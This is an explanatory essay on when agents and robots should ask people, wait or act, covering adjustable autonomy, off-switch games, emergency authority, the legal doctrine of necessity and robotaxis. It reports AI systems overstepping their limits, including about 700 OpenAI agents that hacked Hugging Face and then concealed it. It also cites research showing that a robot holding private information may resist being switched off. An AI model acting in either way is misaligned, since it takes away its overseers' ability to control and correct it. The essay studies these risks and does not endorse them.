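The simplest plan that involves a person is to ask once and use a fallback if no answer comes. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) studied longer plans, after simple ones failed in their own office. Their system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. The users were often away from any screen.

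An early version learned from users' past choices when to decide by itself and when to ask. Once it had learned to ask about something, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news. The researchers then had Friday make the decision itself if five minutes passed without an answer. This helped, but some of the results were dramatic:

- One Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out.
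- Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation that he did not want to give, also after a time-out.
- A third cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- A fourth delayed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

The five-minute rule set the same deadline for falling back on a guess, however bad a wrong guess might be. It allowed five minutes for an answer whether the question was about lunch or about the director.

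Scerri and colleagues replaced it with *transfer-of-control strategies*, sequences of steps planned in advance. In their notation, *H*(5)*A* means that the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A step called *D* allows more time for a decision, for example by delaying the meeting by 15 minutes. For the smoking pan, *HDHA* could mean asking the owner, turning the burner down, asking again and finally acting.

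Their model needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon the human is likely to respond, what waiting costs, and what *D* costs and gains. Let *Q*(*H*) and *Q*(*A*) be the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, *P*(*t*) the probability density of a response at time *t*, and *W*(*t*) the total cost of having waited until then. If the agent takes over at time *T*, the expected value is

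∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) · [*Q*(*H*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + Pr(no response by *T*) · [*Q*(*A*) − *W*(*T*)]

The integral covers the cases in which the human answers in time, and the other term covers those in which the agent has to decide. If the two qualities do not change over time, choosing the best *T* gives the waiting rule above, with *G* = *Q*(*H*) − *Q*(*A*) and *c*(*t*) as the slope of *W*(*t*). The paper also reaches the same conclusion about steady costs: if waiting costs do not accelerate and the chance of a response stays the same, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the human indefinitely.

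Gaining extra time for a human to respond is most useful when her chance of responding is neither very low nor very high. If she is unreachable, she won't answer in the extra minutes, and if she answers promptly, she doesn't need them. Scerri and colleagues also proved that any number of delays can be optimal, depending on the costs and response times.

They implemented the model as a *Markov decision process*, a standard method that lists a system's possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities and rewards of the possible outcomes, then computes the best action for every state. Friday's version had about 2,800 states for each meeting, based on factors such as the user's location, the time left and earlier delays. The penalty grew with repeated delays, and the planner in effect ruled out a fourth.

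The model gives these values for four strategies:

| Strategy | Small meeting, user in the office | Large meeting, user away from the department |
|---|---|---|
| Friday decides at once | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| Ask and wait without limit | −277 | −2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Ask, then decide if no answer comes | 41.9 | 14.6 |
| Ask, delay the meeting, then decide | 42.05 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative number comes from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, which overstates the harm of delaying a meeting. The other rows are more informative. They show that asking is very valuable when the user is at a desk and responds within about five minutes, but gains nothing when a roomful of people is waiting for someone who takes an hour to respond on a handheld device.

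Around ten people used Electric Elves from June to December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings delayed, and the agents usually made at least half of those delays without asking. None of the early disasters happened again after the new planner was introduced. This is good evidence that the method works in an office, although the users included the researchers who built it, and no comparison group used the old system during the same months. Some users also adapted to the agents, arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and moved the meeting.

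The researchers varied the penalties in the planner and found that Friday asked most often when they were intermediate. If a mistake does little harm, Friday can safely guess. If keeping colleagues waiting carries a very high penalty, Friday has to guess, even though its guess may be poor. A home robot would probably show the same pattern, asking about the recycling but not about the fire, and its owner might find this strange.

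For one kind of decision, choosing a speaker, conditions varied so little that the researchers could replace the planner with three lines of code that waited for the human and then decided. The two versions stopped waiting at nearly the same time. A fixed deadline is therefore good enough when reply times and the harm from waiting stay about the same, but both change when a smoke alarm goes off.

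Users also wanted to overrule the planner, so Scerri and colleagues let them forbid actions or situations. Some users banned meetings at lunchtime, and others banned Friday from deciding alone while the user was in the office. These bans work like a deny list, but the planner accounts for them from the start, while a gate only blocks an action at the last moment. If a user forbids every action in some situation, the planner avoids the situation and every step that might lead to it.

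Users could also require an action, which a gate cannot enforce. The planner then looks for a plan that is certain to include it. If a requirement conflicts with a ban, the ban takes precedence by default, and the agent can tell the user about the conflict. Ten constraints from different users also made planning easier, removing 1,180 of 2,760 states and cutting computing time by 28%.

### Deadlines of a few seconds

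The Electric Elves planner divided time into steps. In a fire, long steps may skip the moment when the robot should take over, while very short ones create too many states to compute. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) treats time as continuous, so the plan can switch at any moment.

They tested it on a simulated disaster in which a human incident commander and six fire engines had to divide their efforts among burning buildings. The fire engines' software agents took about half a second to decide, and the commander took about three seconds. The commander's decisions saved 6.75 buildings on average and the agents' saved 5.5, but a decision that came too late had no value.

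Under the best plan, if the commander had control, the decision stayed with the commander as long as more than 3.6 seconds remained, and otherwise passed to the agents. If the agents had control, they handed it to the commander only if more than 3.9 seconds remained, presumably because handing over also takes time. Both limits are slightly longer than the commander's usual thinking time, so a robot that knows how quickly its owner decides could use a similar rule.

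Earlier experiments with the same simulator showed that human input sometimes made the team do worse. The commander sees the whole disaster but not what each engine faces. Schurr and colleagues therefore let the commander and the agents discuss disagreements. When a discussion took nine seconds on average, starting one over an agent's decision was worthwhile only if at least 14.8 seconds remained.

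In a further test, the agents disagreed with the commander 8.7 seconds before the fires would get out of control. Agents that used the plan to choose between discussing and obeying saved more buildings than agents that always accepted or always rejected the commander's decision. The advantage shrank as discussions took longer. The result supports the timing method but does not show how often real commanders are wrong, because the commander was simulated and the agents' objections were useful exactly half the time.

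### One person and several robots

In the worked example, the only drawback of asking the owner was the delay for the robot that asked. When one person answers questions from many robots, each question can also delay the answers to others.

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several AI agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a fact that its task requires, and it can search records for the fact, ask the person, or get on with work that does not depend on it. If the fact is in the records with probability *p*, and each search finds it there with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

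*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / [1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*]

Suppose a home robot searches the family's messages to find out whether the brother is cooking tonight, with *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5. Its chance of success is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second and 14% on the third, so at some point it should stop searching and ask. It may do better to ask earlier if it has laundry to fold, because the answer can arrive while it works. It can also keep searching after it has asked, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

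The question a person should answer first depends on what other questions are waiting. Wang and colleagues proved that no method that scores each task separately can always find the best order. Their method estimates how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average within 0.07% of the optimum, and 18% to 31% below those of three common rules for when to ask.

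The model fits a remote operator's ordinary day better than an emergency. It assumes that each minute of delay on a task does the same harm, that the person's answers are always right, and that no agent can finish its task without the missing fact. The agents therefore have no fallback if they don't learn that fact by a deadline, and must keep trying until they do.

An owner can learn something from the fact that a robot asks a question. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI and the human each know something the other does not, and both asking and checking carry a penalty. Suppose that switching off the hob is a mistake only if there is food in the pan and the owner's brother is at home. The robot can see the pan, and the owner knows whether her brother is home. If the robot asks only when it sees food, she learns from the question that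 there is food in the pan, and she can say no if her brother is home.

If the robot asks every time, the question no longer tells her anything. She may then approve every request, or she may refuse whenever her brother is home and leave the burner on under forgotten oil. Let *q* be the chance that there is food in the pan, *b* the chance that the brother is home, and *f* the value of switching off the hob when there is no food. If she always refuses when he is home, the extra questions lose

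(1 − *q*) · [*b* · (*f* + cost of checking) + cost of asking]

A real robot could avoid much of this loss by sending a photograph with its question.

### When the person is wrong

The example so far assumes that the owner always answers correctly. Suppose instead that she is right with probability *p*, whether the pan is half full or full. Asking her then gains 27*p* − 21 compared with acting alone. The gain is 6 if she is always right, 3.3 if she is right 90% of the time, and zero if she is right about 78% of the time. Below that, the robot does better acting alone, even if she answers instantly.

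*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly reduces the off-switch game to the probability that the person prefers the action and the probability that she decides rationally. The robot then has to choose whether to trust its own belief or hers.

The kind of mistake the owner makes also matters. If she approves everything without reading, the robot does what it would have done anyway but loses time waiting for her answers. An owner who panics and says no is more dangerous. Even if she stops every bad action, the gain from asking disappears if she also refuses 29% of the good ones.

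People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as a person who allows an action of value *U* with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* means more random decisions. With *β* = 10, the owner would allow 95% of the good actions and 12% of the bad ones, and her answer would be worth 4.3 instead of 6. With *β* = 30, asking her would do more harm than good. As an example of someone a robot should not ask, they describe a toddler alone in a self-driving car, to whom it would be irresponsible to offer an off switch.

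A person who knows what she wants can also be mistaken about what is happening. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and others extended the off-switch game to cases in which the robot and the human have different information, and found that private information can give even a robot with the right goals a reason to resist being switched off. For example, a robot that sees a fire its owner cannot see may expect her to switch it off because she doesn't know about the fire.

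*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead gives the robot a small set of separate goals that guarantee it accepts correction in a version of this game. According to *The Oversight Game*, the method ranks these goals in strict order and does not depend on the robot being unsure what people want. This removes a weakness of the original argument, in which a confident robot has little reason to ask. But if accepting correction always comes first, the robot must obey the owner's mistaken "no" even when disobeying would save the kitchen.

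In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examined what is lost when a robot obeys every order. A person gives a series of orders that mostly, but not always, match what she wants. One robot follows each order literally. Another uses the orders to estimate her preferences and then does whatever would satisfy them best. They prove that if the second robot's model of her is correct and it makes full use of the evidence, it never does worse on average than the obedient robot. Unless she always gives the best order, it does better, which is possible only because it sometimes disobeys.

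The result depends heavily on the model being correct. In simulations with ten possible actions, a robot unaware of some things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply obeyed. A robot that considered extra, irrelevant things erred towards obedience and still did better than the one that simply obeyed.

Suppose an owner is seasoning a cast-iron pan, which means deliberately heating the oil until it smokes, and she tells her robot to leave the hob alone. If the robot knows only about fire risk, gas bills and air quality, it can't explain her order, because leaving the hob on is worse in all three respects. It would conclude that her order was a mistake and would turn the hob off. A robot that also considered, even vaguely, what people use pans for could make sense of the order.

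Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot can notice this problem by obeying the first few orders, ten in their test, and checking whether its model can explain each one. If the model can't explain many of them, it is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. With this check, the robot did better when its model lacked features and no worse otherwise. They advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but err on the side of obedience until then. A drawback for emergencies is that ten orders about laundry provide little evidence of whether the robot understands fires.

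### Refusing harmful commands

Some orders are harmful enough that a robot should question them even if it usually obeys. Human–robot interaction researchers Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz had a small humanoid robot stand on a table and told it to walk forward. It refused because it would have fallen off the edge. It walked forward after the person giving the order promised to catch it.

One robot checked five things before obeying an order: whether it knew how to do the task, whether it was physically able to, whether it could do so now given its other goals, whether the speaker had the authority to give the order, and whether the action would break a rule. These checks let the robot give a reason for refusing, which the person can then correct. But when the robot was on a table, it had only the person's word that somebody would catch it, and the person could have been lying. *When Robots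 Say No* (2025) has since proposed a benchmark for robots that refuse commands.

Guide dogs are a much older example. A dog that hears "forward" at a kerb is supposed to stay put if a car is coming, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*. This works partly because trainers teach the dog a few clear dangers, such as traffic and steep drops, and partly because the dog disobeys by staying put. If the dog is wrong, its handler loses a few seconds and can give the order again.

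A robot that enters a kitchen after its owner told it to stay out is overriding a prohibition rather than declining a request, so a mistake can cause new damage before anyone can object. This is a reason to let robots refuse orders more freely than they break prohibitions, although refusal is not always the cautious choice. If the owner shouts "switch off the hob!", the pan keeps heating while the robot considers whether she means it.

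The main objection to letting a robot judge its own exceptions is that it may judge wrongly. Harmful orders are so rare that even a robot with good judgement would be wrong most of the times it refused. Suppose one order in 1,000 is harmful, and the robot recognises 95% of harmful orders but also mistakes 5% of harmless ones for harmful. Out of 1,000 orders, it would refuse about 51, about 50 of them by mistake.

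If the robot asks "are you sure?", each of these mistakes delays a task by a few seconds instead of leaving it undone. But 50 needless questions for every harmful order would soon lead to approval fatigue. The robot could ask only about orders that would do serious and lasting damage, such as throwing water on burning oil, and obey the rest.

The robot also needs to know whose order it is questioning. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over if it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual driving by accident. The home robot's owner could settle some of this in advance by noting next to each entry on her lists who can approve it. Then, while she is on a plane, her brother could approve switching off the hob, but her four-year-old could not.

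## Authority to act in an emergency and how it goes wrong

If the owner is on a plane and her brother is out, nobody suitable can answer the robot's questions. She can prepare for this by giving the robot emergency authority, which is permission, given in advance, to act without instruction when stated conditions hold. An ordinary entry on the allow list, such as "switch off the hob", applies every day. Emergency authority is for actions she would not normally want, so she has to settle four things:

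- the *trigger*, meaning the conditions that must hold before the robot may use the authority
- the *actions* it unlocks
- its *end*, when the ordinary lists apply again
- the *report* the robot must make afterwards

For example, she might write: "If the smoke alarm sounds and the heat sensor over the hob reads more than 200°C, you may enter the closed kitchen, unplug appliances and phone the fire brigade. This permission ends when a person takes over or after 15 minutes, whichever comes first. Then send me a record of what you sensed and did."

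Rules for emergency permission can easily omit when it ends. If the permission has no time limit and a broken smoke alarm never stops sounding, the robot keeps its emergency powers indefinitely. A report of what the robot did cannot undo a mistake, but without one the owner may never learn that the trigger is too broad.

### Braking, pulling up and landing

Emergency authority already works well in some cars and aircraft, where both the trigger and the actions are narrow.

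| System | Trigger | Actions | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | The car is about to hit something and the driver has not braked enough | Brake | The car stops or the driver takes over |
| Ground-collision avoidance | The aircraft is about to hit the ground | Roll level and pull up | The path ahead is clear |
| Emergency landing system | Signs that the pilot may be unable to fly, or a press of a button | Choose an airport, fly there and land | The aircraft stops or a pilot switches the system off |

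A car travelling at 15 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, with brakes that can slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 15² / (2 × 8) ≈ 14 metres to stop. The system must therefore start braking at least 0.94 seconds before the car would otherwise hit the lorry, which leaves no time to ask the driver. Braking late still helps. If the car starts to brake 10 metres away, it hits the lorry at about 8 metres per second, with 29% of its original kinetic energy. In American police reports, cars with automatic braking run into the back of other vehicles about half as often as similar cars without it.

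American F-16 fighters have had automatic ground-collision avoidance since 2014. Software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the pilot has not reacted by the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, the software rolls it level, pulls up and returns control. In 2016, the system saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a hard turn. By the early 2020s, the US Air Force had credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

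The designers of the F-16 system put "do no harm" first, "do not get in the pilot's way" second and "avoid collisions" third. The second priority outranks the third because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them and lose its protection.

Emergency landing systems do much more, but their first real use also went well. Garmin, an American maker of aircraft electronics, sells one called Autoland. A workshop fitted it to a 1984 Beechcraft King Air B200 in February 2025, according to King Air Magazine. On 20 December that year, according to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the aircraft lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet while flying from Aspen to an airport near Denver, and Autoland took over automatically. It landed the aircraft, and no one was injured.

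Early accounts differed on why Autoland had landed the plane. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* reported that the pilot had become unable to fly. In ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the US aviation regulator said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system had activated. Later accounts established that both pilots were conscious. According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, they put on oxygen masks and left Autoland engaged. Flying magazine adds that there was some confusion at first and that the pilots let the system continue because the flying conditions were complex.

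The trigger was therefore slightly inaccurate, because a loss of pressure at that height can knock pilots out but had not done so here. The mistake did no harm, because the pilots could switch the system off and landing was a sensible response to the pressure loss anyway. *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (Thurber, 2025) reports that the aircraft's operator thanked the pilots for their "exceptional judgment". Two qualified people were watching the system during this rescue. One success is also weak evidence of how often Autoland would work, since a system that fails half the time would still have an even chance of succeeding on its first use.

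The confusion is a good reason for a robot to report what it sensed separately from what it concluded. "Cabin pressure fell and nobody responded" would have been more useful to a reporter than "pilot incapacitated". In the kitchen, "smoke alarm, 240°C, no answer to two calls" lets the owner judge whether there was a fire.

### Why broad authority is riskier

If the owner writes "in an emergency, do whatever is necessary", the robot would have the widest powers in the situations where it has the least experience. If a pan becomes dangerous in her kitchen once every ten years, the robot may wear out before it encounters one. A maker can collect data from thousands of homes and add simulations, but kitchens, pans and people differ from home to home. The fighter's software solves an easier problem because its map shows where the ground is.

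Emergencies also interfere with sensors. Smoke blocks cameras, a power cut takes down the home network, and frightened people move and speak in unfamiliar ways. But a pressure sensor works well during a loss of cabin pressure. If possible, a trigger should rely on a sensor that the emergency does not disrupt, such as a heat sensor in a fire.

A robot's emergency actions may be impossible to undo. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a robotaxi pulled over after a collision, which was meant to make things safer, while a pedestrian was trapped underneath it. A robot that breaks a window or empties a fire extinguisher over a hob may likewise detect too late that something else was in the way.

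False alarms add up as well, because real emergencies are so rare. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds for no good reason once a month, so the robot gets 120 false alarms for every dangerous pan. Let *B* be the damage it prevents when the danger is real, *H* the harm it does in a false alarm and *k* the number of false alarms per real emergency. If the robot detects every real emergency, the authority is worth having only if

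*B* > *k* · *H*

Say that saving the kitchen is worth 1,000 spoiled dinners. Switching off the hob in a false alarm spoils one dinner, and carrying a hot pan through the house does as much damage as 20. Requiring a heat sensor to agree with the smoke alarm cuts the false alarms from 120 to 12, but the robot then misses half the real cases. If both actions would save the kitchen equally well, the net gain in dinners over ten years is:

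| Trigger | Switch off the hob | Carry the pan outside |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke alarm alone | 1,000 − 120 = 880 | 1,000 − 2,400 = −1,400 |
| Smoke alarm and heat sensor | 500 − 12 = 488 | 500 − 240 = 260 |

The made-up numbers suggest that, in general, the more drastic an action is, the stricter its trigger needs to be. A single "emergency" setting for every action will therefore be wrong for some of them. An owner would do better to let the robot switch off the hob at the first sign of smoke and take the other actions only once a fire is confirmed.

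### Prohibitions without exceptions

So far the robot has done only things the owner permitted. A harder question is whether it may break one of her prohibitions to prevent a greater harm.

One answer is that a robot should never break a rule on its own, even in an emergency. A robot that may break a rule for a good enough reason will sometimes wrongly think it has one. If it is a capable planner, it may also treat the exception as another way to reach its goal. People can exploit the exception too, for example by playing a recording of a smoke alarm through the letterbox to get the robot to open the door. An absolute rule is also easier to test. A maker can check that the robot never opens the door without approval, but to check that it opens the door only when justified, the maker would need to agree with the robot about every possible justification.

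Microsoft took this side in Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, published in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *People matter more than AI* reports that a model must fail a task if completing it would require breaking the code's rules, instead of finding a way round them. Helping to get the job done does not excuse a violation. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that any violation counts as a failure in itself.

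Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited an incident from that July as a warning. About 700 OpenAI agents that were testing cybersecurity capabilities had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some tried to hide what they had done. This supports the worry about capable planners, although the agents were pursuing a task and not trying to rescue anyone. Scoring well on a test is a much weaker excuse for breaking a rule than a robot would have in saving a child.

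Under the draft, a company's policy could override an owner's instruction about the door. Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* gives the draft's order of priority: absolute constraints, such as those on weapons capable of mass harm, then the policies of the business that operates the model, then the user's preferences. If a home robot followed this order, "do not open the front door" would be a user's preference. If the company running it had a policy of opening doors for firefighters, the draft would permit the robot to follow that policy instead.

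When Microsoft published its draft code of conduct, it was not yet using the draft for training and planned to revise it before using it to guide development from 2027. Microsoft warns that models may behave differently in ambiguous or novel situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. Emergencies are usually both, so a maker who wants a prohibition to hold in a fire should also enforce it with a gate that blocks the prohibited action.

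### Necessity and breaking the glass

Rules for people usually allow exceptions. Under the legal doctrine of necessity, a person may break a rule to prevent a clearly greater harm if there is no reasonable lawful alternative.

In 1908, Vermont's Supreme Court heard the case of a family who had tied their boat to a private dock on Lake Champlain during a storm. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm wrecked the boat. The court held that the danger from the storm entitled the family to use the dock without permission. Two years later, Minnesota's Supreme Court decided a case about a steamship that had stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. The crew had acted reasonably, but the ship's owner still had to pay for the damage.

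Requiring payment for damage, even when causing it was right, would suit robots quite well. If a robot breaks a neighbour's door to let out smoke, its owner or maker could pay for the door. A maker that had to pay would have a reason to keep such exceptions rare without forbidding them all. But necessity has limits even for people, and some prohibitions apply however strong the reason for breaking them. In 1884, an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors of murder after they killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive.

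Hospitals offer a closer model. Their computer systems normally let staff open only the records of patients they are treating. In an emergency, a doctor who is not on a patient's list can "break the glass" by confirming that she needs access and, usually, giving a reason. She then sees the record at once. The system logs the access, and somebody can review it later. Refusing access could kill an unconscious patient who is allergic to penicillin, while an unjustified look at his record would mainly harm his privacy.

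Review works partly because the doctor knows she could lose her job for looking up her ex-husband's records. A robot has no job to lose, so review can't deter it in that way. Review can still help because the owner can narrow the conditions that trigger an override and the maker can correct the software, but only after the first bad decision. Reviewing one override a year would also be easier than reviewing 40 a day, which could lead to approval fatigue.

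### A child behind a locked door

Suppose the pan has caught fire. The robot has switched off the hob, but the oil is still burning. The owner is swimming, and their four-year-old is in the bedroom. The front door is locked, and "open the front door" is on the deny list.

| | The kitchen is on fire | The robot has mistaken a smoking steak for a fire |
|---|---|---|
| The door stays shut | Smoke may trap the child | Nothing happens |
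| The robot opens the door | The child can get out and help can get in, but air may feed the fire | The child may walk into the road |

If the prohibition is absolute, the robot keeps the door shut while the flat fills with smoke. It is hard to believe any owner would want this. The owner may have written the rule to keep the child safe.

A robot that may weigh the harms will probably open the door, but it will do so even on fairly weak evidence. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the fire is real. If keeping the door shut in a real fire does ten times as much harm as opening it in a false alarm, opening is better whenever 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. A robot that is 90% sure there is no fire should therefore unlock the door. The greater the harm it might prevent, the less evidence it needs, so a burglar with a recorded alarm only has to raise *p* above 1/11. This is the best argument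 for absolute rules, because the problem arises even when the robot reasons correctly.

The owner can avoid most of the problem by writing the exception herself: "Do not open the front door, except when the smoke alarm and the heat sensor both show a fire. Then you may lead the child out and stay with her, or let firefighters in." The robot still has to recognise a fire and a firefighter, but it no longer decides how much danger justifies breaking the rule. Its gate can check both sensors, and a recording played through the letterbox cannot trigger the heat sensor over the hob.

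She cannot foresee every emergency. A gas leak, for example, would set off neither sensor, so the robot would leave the door shut. Despite this drawback, treating the list as absolute apart from its written exceptions still seems the better choice for today's home robots, given how often capable AI agents exceed their permissions in tests. Some entries, such as "never throw water on burning oil", need no exceptions because breaking them never helps.

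### Least harm, fewest actions

Several writers have proposed general rules for cases that no list covers. Weibing Wang, in *A Comprehensive Solution for the Safety and Controllability of Artificial Superintelligence* (2024), offers three principles for an AI system that would violate one of its rules whatever it did:

- *Minimal harm:* If some harm to people is unavoidable, choose the option that does least.
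- *Conservative:* If the extent of the harm is unclear, take as few actions as possible.
- *Human decision:* If there is enough time, leave the decision to a person.

For the child behind the door, the principle of minimal harm favours opening it, assuming the fire is real. But the robot is rarely certain how bad a fire is, so the conservative principle could apply instead. That principle calls for the fewest possible actions, which here means doing nothing and leaving the child inside. The principle of human decision does not help while the owner is swimming, and Wang does not say how much time is enough.

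Even a rule of minimal harm can leave the robot without an answer. Wang explains that if two options do equally severe harm, the system should choose the one that affects fewer people, and if they affect equally many people, it should choose the less severe harm. Suppose that opening the door would save the child from serious burns but let smoke into a stairwell where five neighbours would start coughing. Most people would open the door, but the robot can't reach that decision from Wang's two comparisons, because keeping the door shut harms fewer people while opening it does less severe harm.

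Wang also proposes a test for unlikely accidents, since a robot that had to rule out every possible harm could do nothing. The test multiplies the severity of the possible harm by its probability and permits the action if the result is below a small threshold. Suppose the child's death counts as 1,000, the threshold is 1, and opening the door brings a 1% chance that she runs into traffic and dies. The result is 10, so the robot must not open the door. But if staying inside brings a 30% chance of death, keeping the door shut scores 300. The test is meant for ordinary days, when doing nothing is usually harmless. In an emergency, the robot also has to calculate the risk of waiting and compare it with the risk of acting.

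Wang does not expect an AI system to solve such dilemmas perfectly, because people disagree about them too. Wang wants ethical experts to help write the rules, and suggests allowing exceptions only in specific fields, because they could lead a system to misjudge a situation and do something dangerous. Wang also recommends starting with strict rules and relaxing them once a system has proved safe. This works for laundry, because the robot can be observed doing it safely every day. A robot that meets one fire in ten years provides too little evidence of how safely it handles fires, so its maker would have to rely on drills and simulations.

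### "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo"

Gavšin (2011), in *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, a doctoral thesis from Tallinn, uses a simpler principle for unforeseen situations, "Don't Do Things You Can't Undo". A gate first checks the designers' rules. If none applies, it estimates how much effort undoing the action would take and blocks the action if that effort is above a threshold. If the gate permits the action, it can also supply the steps for undoing it.

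Gavšin developed two ways of estimating reversibility. One uses the robot's memory of what happened when it took an action and then its opposite. Suppose a robot is 12 units from a wall, moves 10 forward and then 10 back. It ends up where it started, so the move was reversible. If it starts 8 units away, it hits the wall after 8 and then backs off by 10, ending 2 units behind its starting point. The robot can learn from these results to avoid walls without knowing what a wall is.

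In simulations with two robots of very different sizes, the reversibility method learned to predict collisions using only each robot's distance sensors. Its predictions were right 20–40% of the time at first and 70–90% after 3,900 steps. A standard learning program did about 10% better with the small robot and 5% better with the large one, but it received a signal whenever the robot hit something.

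The other method uses a model of the surroundings. It searches for a sequence of actions that would restore the original state and calculates what the sequence would cost. Gavšin tested it on a real robot that had to cover a room of 5 by 4 metres, like a vacuum cleaner, with a movable round object in the way. The room had 80 cells, and the robot made five runs under each of three rules. It then did the same in simulation:

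| Rule | Cells covered | Where the object ended up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push anything | All 80 | 1.5–1.9 metres away on average | Fastest |
| Never push the object | 76–79 | Almost where it started | At least 50% slower |
| Push only if the robot can undo it | All 80 | Very close to where it started | 3–10% slower |

Under the reversibility rule, the robot pushed the object aside, drove round it and pushed it back. In related tests, it also recognised that it could not undo a push into a corner, because it would have no room to get behind the object. This is good evidence that a robot can be careful and still be useful, but it concerns one object in a room that the robot had already explored. For the real room, preparing the possible ways to undo a push took about four hours of computing. In an unforeseen emergency, the robot would not have that time, and it probably would not have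 a good model of what was happening. Gavšin acknowledges that the quality of the robot's perception, planning and simulation limits the method.

For a smoking pan, the principle correctly lets the robot turn off the hob, since the robot can turn it back on. It works less well once the oil ignites. The principle would then block the robot from using a fire extinguisher, even if that were the only way to save the kitchen, because the robot cannot put the foam back. It would still allow the robot to stand still, because the robot can easily start moving again. The principle covers only the robot's own actions, so it ignores the irreversible damage from the fire that follows.

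The front door shows another weakness in the check. On its own, the check would let the robot open the door, because a door is easy to close again, but the four-year-old might leave before the robot closed it. To avoid this mistake, the robot would need to predict how people will respond to its actions and whether it could undo those responses too. Here, the child stays inside because the door is on the deny list, which the robot applies before it runs the check.

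Gavšin does not claim that every irreversible action is bad. A vacuum cleaner removes dust permanently, which is what its owner bought it to do. Gavšin also warns in the thesis that a robot guided by reversibility alone would usually do nothing. In an emergency, it is better to compare how much people could still repair after each choice. For example, a wet, foamy kitchen is easier to repair than a burnt one.

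### Handing over control

Some roboticists would replace Asimov's laws with rules that put responsibility on the people who build and use robots. One rule would let a robot act on its own to protect itself, as long as it can pass control smoothly to somebody else. Designers would decide beforehand which situations call for a handover, who takes over and how. They might also prevent people from overriding the robot briefly when there is too little time for a human to react.

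The King Air shows why this is useful. Autoland kept the aircraft flying while the pilots put on their masks, and they could take back control at any time. If a robot is carrying a burning pan when the owner's brother walks in and shouts "I'll deal with it!", it should first put the pan down somewhere safe, then tell him that the hob is off, the fire brigade is coming and the child is in the bedroom.

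But a smooth handover requires someone who can take over. The owner is swimming and her brother is out, so the only other person in the flat is a four-year-old. The proposal also does not specify whether the robot should open the door before anyone arrives, so it needs a deadline fallback or a written exception as well.

The owner could name more people in advance, such as the neighbour across the landing. She could also let the robot follow the emergency call handler's instructions about the front door, but only during a call the robot itself made to the emergency number. A burglar can imitate a call handler through the letterbox, but would find it much harder to answer that call.

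## What robotaxis show about stopping, asking and acting

Robotaxis regularly encounter roadworks, police officers and ambulances, while a home robot may encounter one fire in ten years. This makes robotaxis the largest public test so far of when a machine should stop, ask or act. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, provided over half a million trips a week in the United States by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026).

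Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety report that found roughly 65% fewer crashes in a year, and Waymo's own figure of 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Tesla's robotaxis did worse than human drivers when they started in Austin, Texas. But an ambulance stuck behind a stalled robotaxi does not count as a crash, so a company can have a low crash rate and still handle emergencies badly.

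### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes they also ask for confirmation from remote assistance, people who answer a car's questions without driving it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

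Waymo (2026) gave a timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state agencies that regulate robotaxis. Some traffic signals were already dark at noon, but the cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for help rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. The cars wait until an assistant replies, so some stood still at junctions where the signals were dark. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or call them back to their depots.

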